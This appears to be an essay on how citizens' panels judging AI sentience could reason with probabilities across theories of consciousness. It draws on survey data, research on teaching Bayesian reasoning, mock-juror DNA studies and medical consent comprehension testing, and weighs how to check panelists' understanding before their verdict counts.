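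At the limits level, nearly everyone could learn to say that no theory is established. Saying what a particular experiment leaves unresolved is harder, because panelists have to remember both what the researchers tested and what they didn't. The Greek workshop suggests that some people would manage it, and a briefing that worked through one experiment in detail, such as Cogitate's, should help more people do so.

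The estimate for recall is based on measurements from other subjects. The estimates for the other three levels are mostly inferred from a few comments, a study of psychology myths and the structure of the theories. Organisers could learn more by giving a few dozen people a weekend's briefing and asking them the four sample questions afterwards.

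## Can panelists reason with probabilities about AI sentience?

Panelists who know what each theory says about a chatbot still have to judge how likely the chatbot is to be sentient, because that affects how much precaution is enough. Nobody can mark that judgement right or wrong, but organisers can check whether a panelist's probabilities are consistent with each other and test the same skills on questions with known answers.

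### Combining the theories

Suppose a panelist is considering one chatbot and three theories. For each theory, the panelist gives a credence, which is how probable they think the theory is on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimate how likely the chatbot is to be sentient if that theory is true. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Theory | Credence in the theory | Chance of sentience if it is true | The two multiplied |
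|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Integrated information theory | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| A biological view | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.13 |

The last column adds up to an overall chance of 0.13, or 13%. The chance under workspace theory is well below 1 because the chatbot may not broadcast information the way the theory requires, and because a conscious chatbot might have no good or bad feelings. The other two chances are above 0 because the panelist may have misjudged what those theories imply for this machine.

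The calculation is easier to follow in whole numbers if we imagine 1,000 equally likely possibilities. Workspace theory is true in 400 of them, and the chatbot is sentient in 120 of those. Integrated information theory is true in 200, and the chatbot is sentient in 2 of those. The biological view is true in 400, and the chatbot is sentient in 8 of those. In total, the chatbot is sentient in 130 of the 1,000 possibilities.

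Workspace theory accounts for 120 of those 130 cases, so the panelist's answer depends almost entirely on how plausible they find that theory and how well they think the chatbot fits it. Doubling the chance of sentience under integrated information theory would raise the total only from 13% to 13.2%. Moving 0.1 of credence from the biological view to workspace theory would raise the total to almost 16%.

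Researchers use more elaborate versions of this calculation. Comșa's *AI and Consciousness* describes a 2026 method by Shiller and colleagues that combines evidence across many theories, including some that deny that running the right program is enough for consciousness. Comșa thinks such estimates can guide decisions, but they depend on which theories are included and can't settle whether a system has experiences.

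### Checks without an answer key

Some combinations of probabilities can't be right, whatever the truth about the chatbot. In the example, the overall figure is an average of the three chances in the table, weighted by the credences, so it has to lie between the lowest chance, 0.01, and the highest, 0.3. A panelist who gave the figures in the table and then put the overall chance at 0.5 would have made a mistake. The check works only if the table covers every possibility, so organisers should add a row for "some other theory". Without it, the panelist could reasonably reply that the extra probability came from a theory nobody had asked about.

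"Sentient and suffering" can't be more likely than "sentient", because anything that suffers is sentient. This is obvious when the two phrases are side by side, but a vivid description can obscure it. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to a group of students, 85% of whom thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A panelist who has just read a chatbot's pleas not to be switched off could make the same error about suffering. Organisers could check for this by asking about "sentient" and "sentient and suffering" in different parts of the questionnaire.

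Organisers can also check how panelists respond to new evidence. If researchers ruled out workspace theory, 600 of the 1,000 cases would remain, and the chatbot would be sentient in 10 of them, so the panelist's figure should fall from 13% to about 1.7%. A complaint of pain should not change the figure if the chatbot would complain just as often without feeling anything. For example, if it would complain in 90% of cases whether or not it is sentient, a complaint leaves 117 cases where it is sentient and 783 where it isn't, so the probability of sentience is still 13%.

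Passing these checks doesn't prove that a panelist understands the issue. Someone who answers 20% to every question about sentience will be consistent, and so will someone who is certain of an absurd theory. The Deliberative Reason Index has the same limitation, since coherent answers can rest on a false belief. A failed check is more informative because it reveals either an arithmetic mistake or a misreading of the questions, and an interviewer can ask the panelist which it was.

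### What people think before a briefing

Panelists would arrive with their own estimates of how likely AI sentience is. The survey of 582 AI researchers that Schwitzgebel cites also covered a nationally representative group of 825 US adults in May 2024 (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*).

| Median probability that an AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
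|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Each figure is the group's median estimate. The 25% for 2034 means that the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance of conscious AI by then. It is easy to misreport this as a quarter of researchers expecting conscious AI by 2034, so a briefing that used the survey would need to explain the difference.

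The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12%, far above their median of 1%, because a minority gave high figures. For 2100, the standard deviation was about 35 percentage points in both groups. The survey defined subjective experience to include perceiving as well as feeling, so a consistent person would rate AI sentience as no more likely than AI subjective experience. Both groups may have changed their minds since 2024, as the models they use have become far more capable.

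Respondents who were given a date and asked for a probability answered differently from those who were given a probability and asked for a date. In the first group, the median member of the public gave a 60% chance of AI sentience by 2100. In the second, the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. People who gave dates couldn't answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues think this may have made their forecasts too early. When they fitted a curve to each person's answers, the median forecasts from the two versions didn't differ significantly. The contradiction may therefore be due more to the question than to the respondents, but an organiser who asked in only one way would not have noticed it.

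Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. Taken literally, this means that at least half of each group would give no consideration to a chatbot with a 13% chance of being sentient, whereas Birch wants society to consider precautions as soon as sentience is a realistic possibility. But the scale equated 50% with "somewhat confident", so some people who chose a number near the middle may have meant that they would need some confidence rather than even odds.

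### Scoring accuracy on other questions

When outcomes are known, researchers often measure the accuracy of probabilities with the Brier score. They count an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast from it, square the result and average over many questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose two panelists each think the same ten claims are true, and eight of them are. If the first gave every claim 80% and the second gave every claim 100%, the first would score 0.16 and the second 0.20, because the second was overconfident. People can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

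Researchers can't use the Brier score to grade panelists' estimates of AI sentience itself. A panelist who says 13% would score about 0.76 if the chatbot is sentient and 0.02 if it isn't, and nobody knows which to record. Even if researchers found out, they could learn little about the panelist's judgement from one answer, since things with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight.

Practice questions with known answers can replace some of this. One kind has the same structure as the chatbot question. For example, a shop buys 40% of its lamps from one factory, 20% from another and 40% from a third, and the shares that arrive broken are 30%, 1% and 2%. What share of all the lamps arrive broken? The answer is 13%, by the same calculation as for the chatbot. A panelist who gets the lamp question right and the chatbot question wrong can do the arithmetic but hasn't recognized that it applies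 to the chatbot.

Another kind tests calibration. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they call 70% likely turn out to be true, and likewise for other percentages. Some questions could come from consciousness science. For example, panelists in a long citizens' assembly could forecast whether the animal experiments planned by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues will support a particular prediction of workspace theory, if the results arrive before the last meeting.

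Short training seems to improve forecasts a little. In tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, volunteers estimated the chances of global political and economic events. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% relative to untrained forecasters, and that the benefit held up over four years. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18 or 0.19. Those forecasters learned how their questions turned out. Panelists could get the same feedback on practice questions, but not on whether the chatbot is sentient. Good practice scores would therefore show that panelists use numbers sensibly in general, but not that their credences about sentience are sound.

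### Teaching people to weigh evidence

Most research on teaching probability is about working out what a piece of evidence implies, which is harder than averaging. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Only about 7% of those who test positive are ill, though many people assume that anyone who tests positive probably is. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people. That makes 8 ill people among the 107 who test positive. Researchers call counts like these natural frequencies.

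Such problems are much easier when they use counts instead of probabilities. In the study *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, 68% of 577 students solved a problem that used natural frequencies, which are counts, but only 36% solved one that used probabilities. After an hour of training, 64% could solve the problem with probabilities. Rewriting the problem therefore helped about as much as an hour of teaching, which is useful for organisers who are short of time.

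Success rates are often lower than this. In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of earlier experiments and found that only 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* reports that about half of 180 students at the University of Regensburg ignored the counts they were given and calculated with probabilities instead, which may partly explain the low rate. Experts who brief a panel may therefore need to show panelists how to use the counts as well as provide them.

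The way people learn the method affects how long they remember it. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer. One group learned to turn probabilities into counts using grids and tree diagrams, and its success rate rose from 10% to 90%. Another group learned Bayes' rule, the standard formula, and its success rate rose from 0% to about 65%. Five weeks later, the first group was still at 90%, but the second had dropped to about 20%.

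Lack of motivation may explain part of that drop. According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, people who had learned the formula stayed at around 70% when they could earn a bonus, though some said they had practised. But Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, found a similar pattern among 113 students. Those who learned the formula did as well at first as those who learned to use tables, grids or trees, but worse four weeks later. Teaching panelists to use counts is therefore safer than teaching them the formula if the assembly meets over several months.

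It is less clear how well panelists could apply this skill to AI sentience. In another experiment in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning*, people read a short explanation of a simple problem and then tried harder ones. They succeeded 81% of the time when the problem involved two tests, but only 40% when it involved one test with three possible results. Most participants in these studies were students, and none had to combine theories of consciousness. The arithmetic for combining theories is easier than for medical tests, but the numbers are harder to get. A doctor can look up how often a test gives false alarms, whereas panelists have to supply their own credence in workspace theory.

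### What jurors made of a DNA match

A study of mock jurors provides better evidence about ordinary adults who hear experts disagree over probabilities. For *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011) showed 480 people a filmed trial about a bank robbery. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Science in the Jury Box* (2007), they had all come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty and deliberated in 60 groups of eight.

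The robber had left two hairs in a sweatshirt, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. People inherit this type of DNA only from their mothers, and unrelated people sometimes share it. The prosecution's expert testified that the match ruled out 99.98% of white men, which left about six possible sources in the area. The defence's expert also counted near matches, because the FBI's laboratory doesn't rule those out, and calculated that the evidence excluded 99.8%, which left about 57 men.

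The jurors did fairly well on the biology. They answered an average of 5.6 out of eight factual questions correctly before deliberating and 5.8 afterwards. After deliberating, 90% could also work out that the defendant's half-brother, who had a different mother, couldn't be the source of the hairs. Nobody in the trial had spelled this out, so these jurors were applying what they had learned.

Jurors found the probabilities harder. *Statistics in the Jury Box*, a companion paper, reports that 40% agreed the DNA evidence was worthless because other men could also have left the hairs. They were wrong, because evidence that narrows tens of thousands of men down to 57 is still useful when combined with other evidence.

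Other jurors may have given the match too much weight by confusing the chance that an innocent man matches with the chance that a matching man is innocent. Even if an innocent man has only a 1% chance of matching, when five men match and nothing else distinguishes them, each has an 80% chance of being innocent. Nearly half the jurors (48%) agreed that the DNA left about a 1% chance that somebody else was the robber, but some could have reached that figure by weighing the other evidence. *Statistics in the Jury Box* makes a rough correction for this. Among jurors who accepted that the DNA ruled out at least 99% of people, 55% agreed with the 1% statement, compared with 39% of those who didn't accept it. The difference suggests that about 16% had confused the two probabilities.

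Panelists could make the same mistake with theories. In the three-theory example, the chatbot has a 30% chance of being sentient if workspace theory is true. If the chatbot is sentient, the chance that workspace theory is true is 120 out of 130, or 92%. A panelist who confused these two probabilities would badly misjudge either the chatbot or the theory.

The jurors' answers also show how a coherence check can expose confusion. One questionnaire statement was that the DNA showed only a 1 in 57 chance that the defendant was the robber, which contradicts the statement that there was about a 1% chance it was somebody else. Among jurors who had been undecided before deliberating, 54% agreed with the 1 in 57 statement and 60% with the 1% statement. Those shares add up to 114%, so if all of these jurors answered both questions, at least 14% of them agreed with both statements.

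Before deliberating, many jurors put the chance that the defendant was the robber at about 50%. *Statistics in the Jury Box* suggests that people often give this number to express general uncertainty, not to say that the chances are equal. Far fewer jurors chose it after deliberating, and the median estimate rose from 80% to 90%. But the case was partly fictional, so nobody can say whether the jurors had become more accurate or only more certain. If a panelist answers 50% about AI sentience, the organiser should ask whether they mean even odds or that they have no idea.

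Some jurors' probability estimates didn't match their votes. Eight of those who voted to acquit had put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 100%, and seven who voted to convict had put it below 10%. A few may have misread the scale, and some who voted to acquit may have believed he was guilty but thought the prosecution hadn't proved it. It would be a mistake to infer a panelist's credence from their vote, or the reverse.

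### Did notes, checklists and discussion help?

The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) describes how researchers gave 60 juries different aids. Ten juries had no aids, and ten could only take notes. Thirty more could take notes and had one other aid. Ten of these could ask an expert questions, ten had a checklist, and ten had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. The last ten juries had all four aids.

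None of these aids produced a significant improvement when the researchers compared juries that had them with juries that had none. When they compared all jurors who had a notebook with all those who didn't, the notebook group did better on factual questions. A similar comparison favoured the checklist. Jurors who used these two aids also did better than jurors who had them but ignored them, though more diligent jurors may have been more likely to use them. A summary of the final report from the National Institute of Justice describes the results as mixed. The jurors were more enthusiastic, and 92% of those with notebooks said the notebooks helped them remember and understand the case.

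The checklist is the easiest aid to adapt for a panel on AI sentience, because it broke a judgement of probability into steps. Its steps were to decide whether the sweatshirt was probably the robber's, whether the samples matched, how many local men could have left the hairs, and how likely it was that the defendant had left them. A panelist could work the same way through which theories are on the list, how plausible each one is, what each implies for the chatbot, and what overall range of probabilities follows.

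The comprehension score rose by only 0.2 questions out of eight after deliberation. The increase was statistically significant, but every jury deliberated, so some of it may have come from answering the same questions twice. Hans (2025) reports in a later review, *Juries Judging Science*, that jurors with less formal education gained the most from deliberation. This is encouraging for a panel chosen by lottery, where a few members may know far more science than the rest.

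Recordings of the discussions showed more misunderstanding than the questionnaires did. About two-thirds of the jurors said, correctly, that they needed to take near matches into account, but in the transcripts some dismissed the defence expert's figure of 57 by repeating an incorrect argument from the prosecutor. Jurors who understood the DNA evidence better were also more inclined to think the defendant guilty. Those who wrote nothing correct when asked to define the evidence put the chance that he was the robber at 55% on average, compared with 74% for those who made two or more correct statements. Hans and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that better educated jurors may simply favour the prosecution. If the best-informed members of a panel gave AI sentience a higher probability than the others did, organisers couldn't assume that the higher figures were right.

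### Words instead of numbers

Experts could describe sentience as "unlikely" or "a realistic possibility" instead of giving panelists numbers. Birch recommends two scales for such language. The first, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), rates experts' confidence in a claim on five levels from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. The second is a probability yardstick, such as one the British government uses for intelligence reports, which ties each phrase to a range of percentages.

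| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Birch recommends using a yardstick, but not necessarily this one. He thinks that one chance in twenty is too high to call remote, that "likely" covers too wide a range, and that something can be a realistic possibility at a probability below 40%. The 40% threshold would be a problem for a panel about AI because a sentience candidate needs only a realistic possibility of sentience. Panelists who had learned this yardstick would think every candidate was nearly as likely to be sentient as not. The chatbot in the example, at 13%, would count as "highly unlikely" to be sentient, even though experts might well call it a candidate.

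People misread such phrases even when a scale defines them. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood phrases, which work like the British yardstick, in 24 countries. They reported in 2014 that lay people tended to read the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A reader who makes this error with "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as less than 10%, will overestimate the risk. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the text gave the numerical range beside the phrase.

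Those tests didn't cover the IPCC's confidence levels, which could confuse panelists in a different way. "We have low confidence that this chatbot is unlikely to be sentient" means that the evidence behind the estimate is weak, but a panelist could easily take it to mean that the chatbot probably is sentient. Organisers could check for this by asking panelists to restate a few such sentences before the experts use them.

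Courts face the same choice between words and numbers. The National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes how an association of forensic laboratories proposed giving jurors words, arguing that they are easier to understand. Hans cites research in which numbers helped jurors tell weak evidence from strong better than words did. But people find a match probability of 0.001 more impressive than one of 1 in 1,000, and those who are less comfortable with numbers often don't recognise that 10% and 10 out of 100 are the same.

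CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, found in one of three small studies that people who were good with numbers responded more strongly to statistics, while others preferred plain categories. It recommends presenting findings in several ways. An expert briefing a panel could say, for example, that sentience is "highly unlikely, meaning between 10 and 20 chances in 100".

### Are exact numbers spurious?

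Some people would object to asking panelists for probabilities at all. Birch points out that there are no agreed, precise probabilities in this area, and Comșa agrees with the philosopher Tom McClelland that agnosticism is the only justified position on AI consciousness. On that view, a panelist who answers 13% has no basis for the number.

The objection is right about precision. Suppose the panelist admits that any credence in workspace theory from 0.2 to 0.6 would be reasonable, as would any probability from 0.1 to 0.5 that the chatbot is sentient if the theory is true. If the panelist's relative credence in the other two theories stays the same, the overall probability could be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Reporting it as 13% would hide most of this uncertainty.

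Agnosticism doesn't imply a particular probability either. An agnostic who divides credence equally between "sentient" and "not sentient" gets 50%, while one who divides it equally between the three theories in the table gets 11%. Adding a fourth theory with the same implications for the chatbot as workspace theory raises the 11% to 16%. Because the result depends on which options are listed, organisers can influence it by choosing the list, and panelists may not notice.

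Demanding exact calculation can also go wrong in practice. Nautilus' *The Odds of Innocence* describes a trial where an expert, Donnelly, gave the jurors a questionnaire and calculators to combine a DNA match with the other evidence. At one step the calculators should have shown 31.6, but the judge objected that his showed zero.

Yet a panel that avoided numbers would struggle to judge precautions. Suppose a licensing scheme cut the chance that a company creates a suffering AI from 20% to 10%. The risk would halve, but on the British yardstick it would be "highly unlikely" both before and after. Ordered categories still allow some consistency checks. For example, a panelist who calls a chatbot "likely" to be suffering can't consistently call it "unlikely" to be sentient. But panelists can't combine estimates based on different theories if those estimates are categories, because they can't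 take a weighted average of "unlikely" and "remote chance".

Ranges are a better compromise because they let panelists express uncertainty and organisers can still check them. For example, each end of a panelist's range for "sentient and suffering" should be no higher than the same end of their range for "sentient". Organisers can also check ranges with practice questions: if panelists are 80% sure that each range contains the right answer, about eight in ten should contain it. Someone could pass the coherence checks by always answering "0 to 100%", so organisers should also ask what would put the truth near each end. A panelist might reply that the chance is near 31% if workspace theory is plausible and the chatbot shares information widely, and near 3% if neither is true. That reply would show more of what the panelist has understood than any single figure.

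How narrow a range panelists need depends on the decision. A panelist who would support licensing at any chance above 1% can do so with a range of 3% to 31%, without settling on 13%. One who would support it only above 10% can't rely on the range alone, and has to decide whether to license companies when the true chance may be above or below 10%.

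## How could understanding be checked before a verdict counts?

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a clinical trial participant's informed consent means little if they don't understand what they are agreeing to. Some research teams therefore refuse to enrol anyone who fails a test of understanding. Panels rarely, if ever, exclude people this way, so most of the evidence on the effects of requiring a pass comes from medicine. A consent test protects the person who takes it, but a test for panelists would protect other people, and possibly machines, from a badly informed vote.

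### How medical researchers test consent

Most researchers check understanding only loosely. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, mostly by asking whether they had any questions. This is a poor check, since someone who has missed a key point may not know there is anything to ask. Only 35% said they used teach-back, which means asking people to explain the study in their own words, then correcting them and asking again. The 88% may also be too high, because an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that staff hadn't confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of them. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies and estimated that about a quarter of participants did not understand the nature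 of the trial they had joined.

Teams that do require people to pass a comprehension test set very different rules. In a study of 129 older people in jail, participants had three tries to answer nine questions correctly (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017, *“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants*). An earlier study by Sudore used seven true-or-false questions and repeated the teaching until people got them all right (described in the National Academies' *Informed Consent and Health Literacy*, 2015). A tuberculosis trial in Botswana required 16 correct answers out of 20 (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011, *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*). A trial in Nairobi required perfect answers within three tries (*Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection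 study*).

| Study | Requirement | Passed on first try | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahalt and colleagues | 9 out of 9, three tries | 46% | 44% passed on the second try, 7% on the third; 3% could not join |
| National Academies | 7 out of 7, repeated teaching | 28% | 52% passed on the second try, 20% on the third |
| Chaisson and colleagues | 16 out of 20, two tries | 80% | Nearly all passed on the second try; 25 people failed twice and could not join |
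| *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* | All correct, three tries | 0% | 45% needed two tries, 55% needed three |

The first-try pass rates depend as much on the rules as on the people tested. In Nairobi, one wrong answer was enough to fail. In Botswana, someone who knew 12 of the true-or-false answers and guessed the other eight would have reached the pass mark of 16 about 64% of the time.

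A total score can also hide what people missed. More than 90% of the Botswana participants knew the purpose of the trial, but only about 65% knew that nobody would tell them whether they were taking the drug or a placebo. Someone could get four questions about placebos and risks wrong and still enrol. A panelist could pass the test through recall alone, so a panel's test would need a separate standard for each level of comprehension.

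Pass rates also vary with schooling and language. In Botswana, 73% of people with no formal education passed at the first attempt, compared with 89% of those educated beyond secondary school. People who chose to take the quiz in English did better than those who took it in Setswana, regardless of education. All the non-native English speakers in Sudore's earlier study needed more than one round of teaching. *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations* found that about 40% of people could explain eight key points at the first attempt, and that those with higher literacy did much better.

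### Testing the briefing instead of the person

A low score may be due to the material. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. They randomly gave each person one of three consent forms, then asked 14 questions without letting anyone look back at the form.

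| Form | Length | Average score | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from a real trial | 21 pages | 66% | 93% |
| Rewritten in simpler language, with tables and timelines | 14 pages | 79% | 96% |
| Short summary | 3 pages | 69% | 96% |

Of the people who read the original form, 31% could name the drug's most common risk, compared with 68% of those who read the 14-page version. A researcher who saw only the first figure might have concluded that ordinary people can't understand trials. The three groups felt almost equally well informed, so asking readers how informed they felt would not have revealed which form was best.

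Organisers can try the briefing on a few hundred people before the panel meets, and rewrite the parts those readers misunderstand. If many of them think integrated information theory is about how intelligent a program is, the writers need to fix the explanation. Trying out the briefing this way is a good reply to anyone who finds it insulting to test citizens, because the panelists needn't sit a test at that stage.

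Consent research also suggests how to improve understanding. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to do this. Better forms and longer conversations with staff raised scores, while videos and computer presentations had no reliable effect overall. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant difference from adding an animation or a video from a physician or a patient. Changing the whole process can produce large gains. In *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment*, conducted in Ethiopia, 43% of people scored at least 75% after researchers had adapted the consent process to local circumstances, compared with 4.7% under the usual process.

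A better briefing may not help the panelists who understand least. Emanuel and colleagues report that their 14-page form did not improve comprehension among less educated and minority participants, though it did no harm. O'Flynn and Sood suggest supplementary videos for panelists who find the material difficult, and sessions with an instructor for those who don't read it. The consent trials support the sessions more than the videos.

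Even a well-tested briefing can fail if a speaker rushes or a panelist misses a morning, so organisers would still need to check what the panel itself has understood. They could use the results in four ways.

| Use of the check | What happens when panelists fall short | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark for each person | Their votes don't count | The panel stops resembling the public |
| Re-teaching until understood | They get more help and try again | Staff may teach the answers rather than the ideas |
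| Minimum for the whole panel | The vote waits, and everyone gets more teaching | Organisers may choose easy questions |
| Scores published beside the verdict | Readers decide what to make of it | Opponents can use any weak score against the panel |

### A pass mark for each person

Suppose a quiz has 12 questions with four options each, and only panelists who get at least nine right can vote. Someone who knows six of the answers and guesses the rest needs three correct guesses out of six, which happens about 17% of the time. Someone who knows eight passes about 68% of the time. A panelist who knows nine but misreads one of those questions has a 42% chance of failing.

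A higher pass mark would stop more people from passing by guessing, but it would also fail more people who know most of the answers. If the mark were 11, someone who knew six answers would almost never pass, but someone who knew ten would fail more than half the time. Retakes help people who slipped, but they also help people who guess. With three tries and new questions each time, someone who always knew half the answers would pass at least once about 43% of the time. More questions would reduce all these errors but make the exam longer.

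Medicine has no standard pass mark that lay panels could use. *Toward an open access genomics database of South Africans* notes that three established consent questionnaires give little guidance on how to use a person's score when deciding whom to recruit.

A strict test also changes who is left. The Harvard Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' genomes and health data without promising them privacy, and applicants must answer every question in an online exam correctly. *Harvard Personal Genome Project* (Ball, Bobe and colleagues, 2014) reports that people created 2,294 accounts in about a year and a half, and that 674 of them stopped at the exam, although they could retake it. The researchers think many of those who dropped out during enrolment had realised that they didn't want to take part. That is a good outcome for a project that wants committed volunteers, but a panel that lost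 29% of its members this way would no longer resemble the public, which is half of the reason for listening to it.

A pass mark would probably exclude some groups more than others. O'Flynn and Sood report that among people who arrive at deliberative polls knowing little, the better educated learn more. A pass mark would therefore tend to exclude people with less schooling, who may weigh risks to machines against burdens on people differently from other panel members. In the jail study, even the loss of four people may have left conditions such as dementia underrepresented.

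Making panellists pass a test before their votes count would also remind many Americans of the literacy tests that Southern states used to keep Black citizens from voting. Election officials could give a Black applicant a harder passage to interpret and decide for themselves whether the answer was good enough. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationwide. A panel's test would differ because nobody has a right to sit on a panel, everyone would answer equivalent questions, and markers wouldn't know whose answers they were reading. But even a fairly marked test can take votes from people who went to worse schools. Organisers have better uses for the results than taking away votes.

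### Teaching again until panelists understand

Trials that combine a test with more teaching lose few people. In the jail study, 97% of participants eventually answered everything correctly. Panel organisers could use the same method without excluding people who still fail. After each briefing, a staff member would ask every panelist to explain one or two ideas, then correct any mistakes and ask again later. Anyone who still struggled after three attempts would keep their vote, and the organisers would record the result.

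These checks would take a manageable amount of time. If 100 panelists needed as many attempts as the people in the jail study, staff would hold about 164 conversations. At ten minutes each, ten staff members could finish in under three hours. A panel would probably need longer, because theories of consciousness are harder to explain than the rules of a health study.

Panelists might accept a check of their understanding more readily if they can try it more than once. In *Using provocative design to foster electronic informed consent innovation*, participants generally welcomed questions that checked their understanding of a study, but widely rejected a version that allowed only one attempt. They also wanted to know beforehand that there would be questions and what they were for.

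One objection is that staff will teach to the test. Consent researchers can do this openly, and the Harvard project gives applicants a study guide, because the questions cover what participants need to know. A panelist, however, needs to do more than repeat set answers. In one trial in Nishimura and colleagues' review, elderly volunteers were asked to repeat a quiz up to three times if they made any mistakes. They averaged 89%, against 69% for the comparison group, but some of that gain may have come from remembering the questions. In the Botswana trial, people who passed only on the second attempt were more likely than others to fail later quizzes, which suggests that some had not understood the material securely.

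Organisers can make coaching less useful by asking about the same idea in a different way each time. If a panellist wrongly says that moving a program to new chips would matter to a workspace theorist, staff could explain why it wouldn't, then ask about a program that stays on the same chips but stops sharing information between its parts. Someone who had memorised "it makes no difference" would get the new question wrong. It would also help if the question writers had no part in the teaching.

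Repeated teaching can also put pressure on panelists. If a panelist believes that no program could ever feel anything, and staff send them back for more teaching three times, they may learn to say whatever ends the conversation. Staff should therefore ask panelists what a theory's supporters would say, and never require them to agree with those supporters.

### A minimum for the whole panel

Organisers could instead set a standard for the whole group. For example, they might postpone the vote unless at least 80% of panelists could explain why two theories of consciousness lead to different conclusions about the same chatbot. No panelist would lose their vote, and if the group fell short, everyone would get more teaching.

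A group standard lets organisers test much more of the briefing. They could write 40 questions and give each of 100 panelists a random ten, so that about 25 people answered each question. With so few answers, the result for any one question could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low, but results for a whole topic would be more reliable. The organisers would also have to correct the results for guessing before comparing them with the minimum.

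Requiring a minimum share of panelists to pass the test gives people reasons to manipulate the result. Organisers who are short of money may choose easy questions to avoid paying for another weekend. Panelists who expect to lose the vote could fail on purpose, and if the minimum were 80%, 21 failures out of 100 would be enough to miss it. They would have less reason to do this if a bad result could delay the vote for a fixed time but not cancel it.

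Whoever writes the questions also gains power over the panel. Suppose the answer key says that a chatbot's complaint is no evidence of pain. A panelist who defensibly thinks it is very weak evidence would lose a mark. If enough panelists thought so, organisers could send the panel back for more teaching until it gave the official answer.

Even honest writers make serious mistakes. In Botswana, an English quiz question said that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage, but the Setswana translation said it would help protect the liver. This changed the correct answer from true to false. Chaisson and colleagues discovered the error only when they analysed the data. Under the original key, people who understood the Setswana sentence and answered correctly would have lost a mark. Five of eight new translators also read the Setswana phrase for "sugar pill" as "diabetes pill".

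O'Flynn and Sood complain that organisers usually reveal too little about how they produce briefing materials, including which experts they consulted and whether any organisation had a veto. The same openness would help with a test. Organisers could publish the questions and answers after the event and name the supporters of rival theories who approved them. Panelists should be able to challenge a question, and organisers should drop it if reviewers from the rival camps can't agree on the answer. Organisers have to publish the minimum before the first session, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing how the panel is likely to vote.

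### Publishing the scores beside the verdict

A panel could also deliver its verdict regardless of its scores on a comprehension test, and publish the scores with the verdict. For example, a panel of 100 might report that it voted 60 to 40 for legal protections for some AI systems, and that 70 of its members had passed the test.

| | For protections | Against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 35 | 35 | 70 |
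| Failed | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Whole panel | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The panelists who passed are evenly divided, so the 20-vote majority comes entirely from those who failed. A minister who saw only the 60 to 40 vote would think that informed citizens favoured protections. If those who passed had split 42 to 28 and those who failed had split 18 to 12, the overall vote would have been the same, but the minister could be more confident that misunderstanding had not produced the majority.

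Some of the 25 supporters who failed might support protections however much they learned, so the table doesn't show that protections are a bad idea or that confusion affected these votes. Organisers could find out whether it did by reteaching all 30 people who failed and holding a second vote. If the 30 still split 25 to 5 in favour once they could explain the issue, the majority would no longer depend on people who didn't understand it. If they split 15 to 15, the whole panel would be tied.

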